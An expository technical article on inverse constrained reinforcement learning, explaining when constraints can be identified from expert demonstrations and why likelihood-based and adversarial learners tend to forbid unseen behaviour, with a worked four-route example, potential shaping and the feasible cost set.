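# Which constraints can be identified from demonstrations, and why learned constraints forbid too much

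## Constraints, experts and what it means to identify a constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is the task of inferring the rules an expert was obeying from records of what the expert did. A programmer can usually specify what a robot is for, but listing everything it must not do along the way is much harder, because most of those rules are so obvious to people that nobody states them. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A person who does the job well already follows such rules, so in principle a learner could infer them from that person's behavior.

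Constraint inference grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an expert wants. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) takes the expert's aim as known and infers only the constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) extends that method to continuous states and actions. Some papers use the term "inverse constraint learning" instead of inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). Control engineers study nearly the same problem under the name "constrained inverse optimal control", and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) combines the two traditions.

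Identifying constraints is hard because the demonstrations contain only permitted behavior. An expert who never uses a certain bridge may know that it is closed, or may have no reason to cross it.

### Decision problems with a budget

The expert acts in a Markov decision process with states $s$, actions $a$, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $\nu_0$ over starting states, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the process. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total discounted reward.

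A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

Suppose costs are never negative. If the budget is zero, the policy can never use a state-action pair with a positive cost, whether that cost is 1 or 1,000. This is a *hard constraint*, which is equivalent to a set $C$ of forbidden pairs. If the budget is above zero, the constraint is *soft*. For example, suppose each trip on which a driver speeds has a cost of 1, with no discounting, and the budget is 0.2 per trip. A driver who speeds on one trip in five satisfies this constraint.

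Whether a constraint is hard or soft affects what a learner can infer from a demonstration. Under a hard constraint, every state-action pair that an obedient expert uses is permitted. Under a soft one, the expert may use pairs with positive cost, so the learner can't assume that a demonstrated pair has zero cost. Notation varies between papers. For example, Zhang and colleagues write a hard constraint as $c(s,a)\le 0$ at every step, so their costs can be negative for pairs well inside the limit.

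Much of the theory describes a policy by where it spends its time. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

$$\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. The expected discounted reward is then $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ divided by $1-\gamma$, and the same goes for cost. Not every list of shares is possible, since a policy cannot spend time in a state without getting there. The possible ones are exactly the non-negative $\mu$ that satisfy the *Bellman flow equalities*, one for each state:

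$$\sum_a \mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

The left side is the time spent in $s$, and the right side accounts for the two ways to get there, starting in $s$ or arriving from another state. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the equalities as keeping probability mass consistent with the transitions. Together they define a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.

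Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that one can also recover a policy from its occupancy by dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for its state. In states the policy never visits, that total is zero and the choice of action is arbitrary. Reward and cost are both linear in $\mu$, so solving a CMDP is a linear program. The constraint cuts the polytope with a plane, and the expert's occupancy is the highest-reward point on the permitted side.

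### What goes in and what comes out

The learner starts with the reward, a set of demonstrations and a *nominal model*, which is the decision problem without the unknown constraint. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a generic model of a car might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road the law may limit speed to 100 km/h, and a particular engine may manage no more than 4 m/s². The driver would never exceed either limit in the demonstrations, and the method treats the legal limit and the mechanical one alike.

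The nominal model can also describe a place as it was before something changed. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used later walks to detect a new obstacle.

Constraint learning produces either a cost function or, for hard constraints, a forbidden set. The set may consist of whole states, whole actions, or every state-action pair with a certain feature. Forbidding some pairs can implicitly forbid others. If a state has no permitted action left, any action certain to lead there is also forbidden. Scobee and Sastry apply this rule repeatedly until it forbids nothing new.

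Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, aim to recover the whole set of costs that they count as explaining the expert's policy, rather than a single constraint. Most of the field assumes the reward is known, because otherwise many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same behavior.

A constraint is *identifiable* if the demonstrations and the stated assumptions determine it, either exactly or up to a specified set of harmless changes. This means that all the constraints that the assumptions allow, and under which the expert would have behaved the same way, agree on everything that matters. Identifiability concerns what could be learned from unlimited data, so theorists usually suppose that the learner knows the expert's policy or occupancy measure perfectly, and treat the error from a finite number of demonstrations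 separately. More data reduces that error but does not make an unidentifiable constraint identifiable.

### Two models of the expert

What a learner can conclude from something the expert never did depends on how it supposes the expert chooses.

Suppose the expert is perfectly optimal and the constraint is hard. If a route would earn more than the expert's and the expert never takes it, the route must violate the constraint, because otherwise the expert's route would not be optimal. If the route would earn less, its absence is not evidence of a constraint. Yue and colleagues, explaining their approach informally, treat an equally rewarding route that departs from the expert's as a violation. Under their formal conditions, an unused action is a violation only if it would earn strictly more. Optimality alone supports only the formal version, since an expert may choose between two equally good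 options out of habit.

The other model is the *maximum-entropy model*, in which the expert is good but noisy:

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau\text{ avoids }C]}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau'\text{ avoiding }C}e^{\beta R(\tau')} .$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the trajectory, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids the forbidden set and 0 otherwise, and $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\beta$ measures how closely the expert follows the reward, and the expert behaves randomly when $\beta=0$.

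The model comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Many distributions over routes match the observed averages, such as miles of highway and number of left turns, so the paper chooses the one that adds no preference beyond those averages. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the model to groups of experts who have different preferences but share the same hard constraints. The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation, and later work replaces the entropy of whole trajectories with a step-by-step version called causal entropy.

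Under this model every permitted trajectory has some chance of appearing. With $\beta=1$, a route that is worse by one unit of reward is about 2.7 times less likely. How strongly a route's absence suggests a prohibition therefore depends on how probable the route would be if it were permitted. If that probability is 0.1, the chance that the route never appears in 50 independent demonstrations is $0.9^{50}$, about half a percent, so a learner that never sees it has good reason to suspect a prohibition. If the probability is 0.001, the route would be absent 95% of the time even if permitted, so its absence is very weak evidence.

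Papers often describe a perfect optimizer as the limit of this model as $\beta$ grows. Trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities at every value of $\beta$, so in the limit the expert chooses uniformly at random among the optimal trajectories. Fifty demonstrations of one route and none of an equally good alternative would therefore be extremely unlikely under the maximum-entropy model, although an expert that is perfectly optimal in the ordinary sense could choose the same route every time.

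*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) connects the noisy model with bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for satisfactory decisions instead of the best ones. That seems reasonable as a description of people's errors, but it is less convincing as a description of a skilled person's routine behavior, which makes up most of a set of demonstrations.

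### A change that makes no difference

Some differences between cost functions are invisible in behavior, however much of it the learner sees. The main one is *potential shaping*. Pick any number $\eta(s)$ for each state, the "potential", and replace the cost by

$$c'(s,a)=c(s,a)+\eta(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\eta(s').$$

Take a world with two states, indoors and outdoors, where the agent starts indoors and $\gamma=\tfrac12$. Each step that begins outdoors has cost 1. Let the potential be 2 indoors and 4 outdoors.

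| Action | Old cost | Added by shaping | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 0 | 2 − ½·2 = 1 | 1 |
| Go out | 0 | 2 − ½·4 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay out | 1 | 4 − ½·4 = 2 | 3 |
| Come in | 1 | 4 − ½·2 = 3 | 4 |

Every policy's total cost is exactly 2 higher under the new cost column than under the old one, even though the two columns look like different rules. The total rises from 0 to 2 for staying in forever, from 1 to 3 for going out and remaining there, and from 2/3 to 8/3 for going in and out forever. The increase is always the potential of the starting state, because the amount subtracted for arriving in each state cancels the amount added on the next step for being there, which leaves only the first term.

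Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping a reward in this way never changes which policy is best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it is also the only change that shifts the totals of all trajectories from a given starting state by the same constant. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every step of a loop can carry a positive shaping term, but the discounted sum of these terms is the same for every policy, so looping gains nothing from the shaping. If a run stops after $T$ steps, a remainder of size $\gamma^T|\eta(s_T)|$ is left over unless the potential is zero where the run ends. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works this out for a navigation task with a limit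 of 324 steps.

Unlike rewards, costs come with a budget. In the example, a budget of 1 allows all three policies before the change and none after it. Raising the budget to 3 allows all three again. So shaping a cost is harmless if the budget is adjusted to match, or if the potential averages to zero over the starting states. For a hard constraint, shaping is not harmless in general, because with a budget of zero the new costs would forbid staying indoors. Yue and colleagues therefore set the shaping term to zero in the hard case.

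### Three goals

Papers on ICRL say that they "recover" constraints, and they mean at least three different things by it.

The most demanding sense of identifying a constraint is **recovering the true constraint**, up to harmless changes. Kim and colleagues think this is the wrong target and call it "a red herring on realistic problems". They argue that it is unclear how to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits.

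A weaker goal is **reproducing the expert's behavior**, or at least doing as well as the expert while breaking the true rule no more often. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a single task. When they added noise to the expert's actions in an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, their method did not recover the true constraint exactly, but the policy it produced earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe. A constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do also meets this weaker goal, though it can be much further from the true constraint.

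Another goal is **acting safely and well on a new task**, with a different reward and the same rule. A missing prohibition lets the learner do harm, and a spurious one blocks a good solution that the old task never called for. Recovering the full constraint would be enough, but it isn't necessary. Kim and colleagues observe that the learned constraint has to be right only where the new rewards give the learner a reason to go.

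A paper can easily state one of these goals and measure another. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) states the aim of ICRL as finding the smallest set of constraints that best explains the expert. Its main tests train a policy under the learned constraint, then report how much reward the policy collects before its first violation and how often it breaks the true rule, which the researchers know because they set it themselves. These measures are sensible, but they test the second goal. A policy can score well even if the learned constraint is wrong in most places the policy never goes.

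### Four routes to a goal

The rest of the discussion uses one small example. Four routes lead from a starting point to a goal, and every action is deterministic. Rewards are negative because walking takes effort, so a reward of −2 is better than −4.

| Route | Description | Total reward | Cell found on no other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crosses a lawn | −2 | The lawn cell |
| B | The path the expert always takes | −4 | None that could be forbidden |
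| C | Another path, as good as B | −4 | One cell |
| D | A long detour | −8 | One cell |

The learner has the map, the four rewards and a set of demonstrations that all follow B. It is not told which of the three cells, if any, are off limits. A hard constraint in this example is therefore one of eight sets of cells, from the empty set to all three.

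## Why forbidding everything unseen fits the data best

All eight constraints in the four-route example permit route B, so demonstrations of B cannot rule any of them out. The learner must choose among them some other way, usually by likelihood, which is how probable the demonstrations would be if a given constraint were in force. Under the maximum-entropy model, no constraint that permits the demonstrations has a higher likelihood than the one that forbids everything else.

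### What a constraint changes in the likelihood

Take $N$ independent demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$, multiply their probabilities under the model, take the logarithm and divide by $N$. The result, which is the starting point for the method of Anwar and colleagues, has three terms:

$$\frac1N\log P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid C)=\frac1N\sum_i\beta R(\tau_i)+\frac1N\sum_i\log\mathbb{1}[\tau_i\text{ avoids }C]-\log Z(C).$$

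The reward term is the same for every constraint. The indicator term is zero if $C$ allows all the demonstrations, and minus infinity if $C$ forbids even one state-action pair the expert used. So among constraints that allow all the demonstrations, the likelihood depends only on $Z(C)$ and increases as $Z(C)$ gets smaller.

$Z(C)$ has one positive term for each trajectory that avoids $C$. A further prohibition removes the terms of the trajectories it blocks and adds none, so $Z(C)$ either falls or stays the same. Blocking harmless behavior that the expert never showed does not worsen the fit, because that behavior enters the formula only through $Z(C)$.

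Suppose a new prohibition would block trajectories with total probability $p$ under the current constraint. Adding it multiplies $Z(C)$ by $1-p$, so the log-likelihood per demonstration rises by $-\log(1-p)$, which is roughly $p$ when $p$ is small. Scobee and Sastry state the problem as finding the constraint that blocks the most probable behavior on the nominal model without blocking any demonstration.

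They also point out that if the learner may consider every possible set of state-action pairs, the optimum is always to forbid every pair that does not appear in the demonstrations. The true constraint can't score higher. An obedient expert never uses a pair it forbids, so the true constraint is a subset of this maximal one and its $Z$ is at least as large. The maximal constraint allows only trajectories made entirely of demonstrated pairs, which are the demonstrations themselves and any route that switches from one demonstration to another where they meet.

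Learned constraints can therefore fit the demonstrations well and still be wrong. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a simulated grid when they used fewer than ten demonstrations and a stopping rule that let their algorithm keep adding prohibitions. The predicted behavior matched the demonstrations very closely, but a large share of the prohibitions were false.

The problem remains when states and actions are continuous. In their survey of the field, Liu and colleagues call forbidding every state outside the demonstrations a trivial solution in this setting too. Anwar and colleagues represent the constraint with a neural network and warn that the network tends to overfit when data are limited.

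Maximum likelihood still favors the tightest constraints when actions have random outcomes. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) give each state $x$ a limit $\psi(x)$ on the probability with which any single action may lead into it, from 1 (no constraint) to 0 (a complete ban). They replace the sum over trajectories with a normalizing quantity computed backwards from the end of the task. Tightening a state's limit never increases that quantity, so it never lowers the likelihood of demonstrations that still comply. They conclude that the learner should set the limit on each newly constrained state as low as the demonstrations allow, although their algorithm leaves every neighboring state at least one permitted action.

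### The four routes in numbers

With $\beta=1$, each route's weight is $e$ raised to its reward. The weights are 0.1353 for A, 0.0183 each for B and C, and 0.0003 for D. The table shows each route's probability as we add prohibitions.

| Forbidden cells | A | B | C | D | Gain in log-likelihood per demonstration of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.785 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.002 | – |
| A | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 1.539 |
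| A and C | 0 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.684 |
| A, C and D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |

Forbidding all three cells gives B a probability of 1, the maximum possible, but the strength of the evidence for each prohibition varies greatly. Ten demonstrations of B favor forbidding A by about 4.8 million to 1. Once A is forbidden, they favor forbidding C by about 935 to 1. Once A and C are both forbidden, they favor forbidding D by only about 1.2 to 1. Stopping rules and penalties on size rely on this drop.

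The evidence for forbidding one cell also depends on which other cells the learner already forbids. If only A is forbidden, forbidding D as well would raise the log-likelihood by 0.009 per demonstration. If C is also forbidden, the gain doubles to 0.018, because D is then the only alternative to B. So if C and D are both permitted, wrongly forbidding C makes the evidence for forbidding D look stronger.

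### Absence is evidence only where presence was likely

The gain $-\log(1-p)$ measures how strongly a route's absence suggests that the route is forbidden. This evidence is weak if the expert was unlikely to take the route anyway. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* applies the same Bayesian reasoning to how people learn from events that don't occur.

The principle also keeps a learner from finding some true constraints. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, the agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one, and one of the true constraints banned moving diagonally up and to the left. Their algorithm did not find this constraint, even with 100 demonstrations. A sensible trip would rarely include that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence that it was banned.

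McPherson and colleagues simulated 100 demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of slipping in a different, random direction, then added constraints one at a time. The first three raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth constraint was true, but the sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area the expert had covered. True constraints beyond that edge went undetected. This is probably because the maximum-entropy model gives some probability to moving just outside the usual area and almost none to going far outside it, so the weak evidence that remains favors constraints at the edge.

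*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also describes how forbidding an unvisited state on an optimal path changes the likelihood greatly, while forbidding one in a remote region barely changes it. In an illustration on a six-by-six grid, with 20 demonstrations from two kinds of expert, the algorithm correctly marked the water that nobody could enter, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither kind of expert had happened to visit. Over 50 repetitions of the experiment, about 13% of the states it marked as forbidden were permitted.

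This argument assumes that the learner knows how often the expert would have taken the unseen action if it were allowed. The 935 to 1 ratio against C holds only if the expert chooses between B and C independently on every trip when both paths are open. If the expert takes B out of habit, the ten demonstrations are no evidence about C.

Even a small chance of habit weakens the case a great deal. Suppose that A is off limits and the expert never bothers with D. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that the expert has a fixed favorite between B and C, equally likely to be either, and that otherwise the expert tosses a coin on each trip. If C is permitted, the probability of seeing B ten times is

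$$0.1\times\tfrac12+0.9\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}\approx 0.051 .$$

If C is off limits, the probability that all ten demonstrations show B is 1. The demonstrations therefore favor forbidding C by about 20 to 1. If habit could be ruled out as an explanation, the odds would be 1,024 to 1. As long as habit is possible, more demonstrations of B would barely raise the odds, which can never exceed 20 to 1.

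Modeling the expert as more careful doesn't fix this. As $\beta$ grows, the gain from forbidding D shrinks to zero, because a careful expert would not take the detour anyway, but the gain from forbidding C approaches $\log 2$, about 0.693.

### Why a uniform prior does not help

A uniform prior does not stop the learner from forbidding too much. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a constraint set given the demonstrations is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior, which gives every set the same prior probability, so the most probable set is the one with the highest likelihood. If the learner can choose any set, that is again the set that forbids everything unseen.

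A uniform prior over sets also gives each cell a 50% chance of being forbidden, because exactly half of all subsets contain it. In a world with 1,000 state-action pairs, the learner would start out expecting about 500 prohibitions. Few real environments have that many, which is one reason to prefer priors that favor small constraints.

Part of the problem is reporting only the most probable set. In the four-route example, with a uniform prior and ten demonstrations of B, the set that forbids all three cells has a probability of 54.5%. The set that forbids only A and C has 45.4%, and the other six share about 0.1%. Someone who sees only the most probable set will conclude that D is forbidden. All the probabilities together show that the demonstrations raised the chance that D is forbidden only from 50% to 54.5%, so they provide almost no evidence about D.

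Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a distribution over constraints. The distribution shows how uncertain the learner is about D but doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If the model wrongly assumed that the expert breaks ties at random, the distribution would still give a 99.9% probability that C is forbidden.

### A learner that visits everything

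The way these systems train can also lead to the same failure. Kim and colleagues describe constraint learning as a game between two algorithms. A *policy player* looks for a policy that earns a high reward under the current constraint. A *constraint player* then looks for the cost function that makes the policy player's total cost exceed the expert's by as much as possible. The idea is that high-reward behavior the expert avoided is probably forbidden.

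When training a policy, programmers commonly add an *entropy bonus*, which is extra reward for choosing actions more randomly. Kim and colleagues point out that if the policy player can represent any policy, the bonus leads it to visit every reachable state with at least some small probability, which gives the constraint player an incentive to forbid every state the expert did not visit.

The four routes show how this happens. Let the constraint player assign each of the three cells a cost between 0 and 1. With no constraint yet in place, the policy player follows the first row of the table, while the expert always takes B and pays nothing. The difference in expected cost is

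$$0.785\,c_A+0.106\,c_C+0.002\,c_D ,$$

and it is largest when all three costs are 1. The entropy bonus is what puts D at risk. A policy player that only maximized reward would take A until the constraint player blocked it, and would then take B or C. It would never take D, so assigning D a cost would gain nothing.

This is closely related to the likelihood argument. Anwar and colleagues train their network by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood, and they include an entropy bonus because it makes the trained policy match the maximum-entropy model. Their network gives each state-action pair a value $\zeta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, with values near 1 for permitted pairs. If the network could set each value separately, the gradient of the log-likelihood would be

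$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log\zeta(s,a)}=n_E(s,a)-n_\pi(s,a),$$

where $n_E$ and $n_\pi$ are the average numbers of times per trajectory that the expert and the learner use the pair. For a pair the expert never used, $n_E$ is zero, so the gradient is negative whenever the learner uses the pair at all. Each update then lowers $\zeta$. The learner uses the pair less often as $\zeta$ falls, which makes the push weaker, but the push never reverses. Anwar and colleagues add a penalty on prohibitions to oppose it.

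### Why more of the same data does not close the gap

If experts behaved as the maximum-entropy model describes, every permitted route would eventually appear in the demonstrations, and the learner would have to stop forbidding it.

However, a learner may need many demonstrations to see an unlikely route. To have a 95% chance of seeing a route with probability $p$ at least once, it needs about $3/p$ demonstrations. With A and C forbidden, D has a probability of 0.018, so about 165 demonstrations would be enough. If D's reward were −20 instead of −8, the learner would need about 27 million.

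Real experts may also be less random than the model assumes. Suppose D is permitted, but the expert never takes long detours. The learner still assumes $\beta=1$ and has already forbidden A and C. After ten demonstrations, the odds in favor of forbidding D are 1.2 to 1. After 1,000 demonstrations, all following B, the odds in favor of this false conclusion rise to about 76 million to 1, because the model predicts about 18 trips along D if D is permitted, and the expert made none.

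Some experiments look more encouraging. Scobee and Sastry found that false prohibitions became rarer as they added demonstrations, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* reports that the rate of false prohibitions fell at first and then leveled off. But both studies generated their demonstrations from the maximum-entropy model itself, so the simulated experts were exactly as random as the learner assumed. When the second study enlarged the grid from 25 cells to 100 but kept the number of demonstrations at 20, the rate rose slightly, as one would expect when the same number of demonstrations covers a smaller share of the grid.

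Kim and colleagues trace the failure to this lack of coverage. An expert with one goal keeps returning to the places that are useful for that goal, so even many more demonstrations mostly show the same places. When they trained their network on a single task in a simulated maze, it learned walls that did not exist. They therefore train on several tasks at once, because a different goal can take the expert somewhere new.

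## What the choices of one expert reveal when the reward is known

If the learner knows the reward and the expert is perfectly optimal, any route that would have earned more than the expert's must contain something forbidden. This argument doesn't depend on how often a noisy expert would choose each route, so the expert's habits can't undermine it. However, it settles far fewer cases than likelihood-based inference appears to.

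### Better but unseen

In the four-route example, route A (reward −2) would have earned more than the expert's route B (−4), so A's lawn cell must be forbidden. Routes C and D would not have earned more, so an optimal expert could choose B whether or not they are forbidden. This leaves four of the eight possible constraints, which forbid A alone, A and C, A and D, or all three.

The known reward therefore only partly determines the constraint. Liu and colleagues' benchmark paper describes a preference for small constraints, which would then select the one that forbids only A.

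*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents an early method based on this argument. The method randomly samples trajectories that take less effort than the demonstration but have the same start and goal and obey the known physics and control limits, so each one must break the unknown constraint.

Zhang and colleagues apply the argument to short stretches of a long demonstration. They take 24 consecutive steps, create variants by adding noise to the expert's actions, and simulate the results with a learned model of the dynamics. Each variant's score is its reward over those steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come. Without that estimate, a robot that lunged forward and then fell over could score higher than the expert.

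If the expert is globally optimal and the model and the estimate are exact, any variant that scores higher than the expert must break the rule somewhere. Otherwise, following the variant with the best permitted continuation would give a complete, permitted trajectory that beats the expert's, which contradicts the expert's global optimality. If no permitted continuation exists, the variant scores minus infinity, so it can't score higher than the expert.

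The conclusion is weaker for soft constraints. A policy that earns more than an optimal expert must exceed the budget, but every state-action pair it uses may be acceptable in moderation. For example, if a driver who speeds on every trip would earn more than the expert, speeding that often must exceed the budget, but speeding on one trip in five may stay within it.

### Which step is at fault

The lawn in the example is a single cell, so the learner knows exactly what to forbid. Usually a better route crosses several cells that the expert never visited, and the learner knows only that at least one of them is forbidden. With $k$ such cells, there are $2^k$ ways to mark the cells as permitted or forbidden, and the data rule out only the one that permits them all, leaving $2^k-1$ possibilities.

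If the lawn were three cells wide, there would be seven possibilities for which lawn cells are forbidden. Since C and D could each be forbidden or allowed, 28 of the 32 candidate constraints would remain. Choosing the smallest constraint would not single one out, because forbidding any one of the three lawn cells would explain the expert's choice equally well.

Chou and colleagues point out that learning that a long trajectory is forbidden eliminates few possible constraints. If the trajectory has $T$ states and its start and end are known to be permitted, this eliminates at most one in $2^{T-2}$ of them, or one in 256 for ten states. They therefore also sample trajectories that differ from the demonstration at a single point. If such a trajectory takes less effort than the demonstration, the new point must be forbidden, which can eliminate up to half of the possible constraints.

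One test used a five-by-five grid, which has about 33.5 million possible forbidden sets. A single demonstration left 262,144 of them if the learner used only the fact that visited cells are permitted, and 11,648 if it also used the fact that every shorter path must be forbidden. After four demonstrations with different starts and goals, the numbers were 256 and 3. The last three sets differed in two cells, at least one of which had to be forbidden. No task on the grid could show which cells were forbidden, because no path shorter than a demonstration went through only one of them.

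The same difficulty prevents the learner from identifying the interior of a forbidden region. To prove that a state is forbidden, the learner needs a better trajectory on which it is the only forbidden state, so that trajectory must enter it directly from a permitted state. Chou and colleagues prove that the learner can therefore be certain only about forbidden states within one step's length of the region's edge.

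In their survey, Liu and colleagues illustrate ICRL with a learner that plans the shortest path. If the expert took a different path, the learner marks a region the expert did not visit as infeasible and plans again, repeating this until the two paths match. The illustration does not address which part of the rejected path violated the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues checked their variants against the true constraints of five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of the higher-scoring variants contained a real violation, and 75% to 100% of the individual states on them were violations. Violations often came late. For a running robot that had to stay in front of a certain position, none of the variants broke the rule on the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last. Some of these percentages are less impressive because violations were also common in the benchmark's ordinary suboptimal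 data. For a walking robot with a speed limit, 97% of the states on the selected variants were violations, compared with about 74% in the ordinary data.

The learner can't identify which step of the variant violates a constraint, so the method raises the average cost along the whole variant. A network trained on this signal alone rejected every transition in the suboptimal data, although the true constraints allowed between 26% and 77% of them. Adding the information that the expert's own states were permitted raised the share it accepted to only 1% to 15%. The inference supplies only prohibitions, so the network has no evidence about what is permitted away from the demonstrations. The full method adds a penalty based on the conditions for the expert's actions to be locally optimal. It accepted between 20% and 68% of transitions, and for every robot this was still less than the true constraint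 allowed.

### The feasible cost set

Yue and colleagues turn the inference into a condition on every state-action pair. They suppose that the learner knows the expert's whole policy, and they use the *reward advantage*:

$$A^r(s,a)=Q^r(s,a)-V^r(s).$$

Here $Q^r(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert's policy afterwards, and $V^r(s)$ is the expected total reward for following the expert's policy from $s$ onwards. A positive advantage means that departing from the expert's policy once would increase the expected total reward. $Q^c$ and $V^c$ are the same totals for cost.

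According to their main lemma, a cost function belongs to the *feasible cost set* if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

- If the expert sometimes takes $a$ in $s$, the pair is *expert-consistent*, and $Q^c(s,a)=V^c(s)$.
- If the expert never takes $a$ in $s$ and its reward advantage is positive, the pair is *constraint-violating*, and $Q^c(s,a)>V^c(s)$.
- If the expert never takes $a$ in $s$ and its reward advantage is zero or negative, the pair is *non-critical*, and $Q^c(s,a)\le V^c(s)$.

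With a hard constraint, the expert's total cost is zero, so any action that costs more breaks the rule. With a soft constraint, the expert must have used the whole budget if some unused action has a positive advantage. If any budget were left over, the expert could take that action with a small probability, stay within the budget and get more reward, which contradicts optimality. An action that costs more than the expert's would therefore exceed the budget.

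The lemma assumes either a hard constraint, or a soft constraint and a deterministic expert. Under a soft constraint, an expert who mixes actions may combine a high-cost action with a low-cost one, and the learner would know only their average cost. The assumption therefore excludes a driver who speeds at random on one trip in five, although such mixing is often optimal under soft constraints.

The three conditions lead to an explicit formula. They require the cost advantage $Q^c-V^c$ to be zero for the expert's actions, positive where the reward advantage is positive, and zero or negative elsewhere. Yue and colleagues write it as the reward advantage times a scaling factor $\zeta(s,a)$. Since $Q^c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost plus the discounted cost to come, rearranging gives

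$$c(s,a)=\zeta(s,a)\,A^r(s,a)+V^c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^c(s').$$

The last two terms are potential shaping, with the expert's expected future cost as the potential. For a hard constraint, this potential is zero, so $c=\zeta A^r$. The factor $\zeta$ must be strictly positive wherever the advantage $A^r$ is positive, or the formula would assign no cost to an action that has to be forbidden. Because costs can't be negative, $\zeta$ must be zero wherever the advantage is negative.

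The table applies this to the first step of each route, without discounting, assuming the expert would then follow that route to the goal.

| First step | Reward advantage | Class | Cost by the formula | What optimality alone shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward A | +2 | Constraint-violating | Positive | Forbidden |
| Toward B | 0 | Expert-consistent | 0 | Permitted |
| Toward C | 0 | Non-critical | 0 | Nothing |
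| Toward D | −4 | Non-critical | 0 | Nothing |

In practice the learner has to estimate the transitions and the expert's policy. A further lemma describes how these errors carry over into the costs. With hats marking estimates, for every cost function $c$ in the true feasible set there is a $\hat c$ in the estimated set such that

$$|c-\hat c|\le\gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)V^c\big|+\big|A^r-\hat A^r\big|\,\zeta .$$

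The first term comes from errors in the transitions, and the second from errors in the reward advantage, which depends on both the transitions and the expert's policy. Yue and colleagues also show that $\zeta$ is at most the largest allowed cost divided by the smallest nonzero size of the reward advantage. If the largest cost is 1 and the smallest advantage is 2, an error of 0.1 in the advantage changes the cost by at most 0.05. If the smallest advantage is 0.01, the bound for the same error is 10, which is useless because no cost can exceed 1.

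Under a hard constraint, any positive cost is a complete ban, so a small error in cost can matter a lot. Suppose a slight error in the estimated transitions makes route C look 0.01 better than B. C then moves from non-critical to constraint-violating, and the learner forbids it. The lemma measures the change in costs, which can be very small even when the set of permitted routes changes.

### What minimality decides

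The formula gives C and D zero cost because of how Yue and colleagues define the set, not because the demonstrations show that either is permitted. They start with all the cost functions under which the expert is optimal, then keep only those that make the fewest state-action pairs more costly than the expert's behavior. They acknowledge in their proof that, under a hard constraint, an unprofitable action could have any cost and the expert would still be optimal, and they choose zero only because the set must be minimal.

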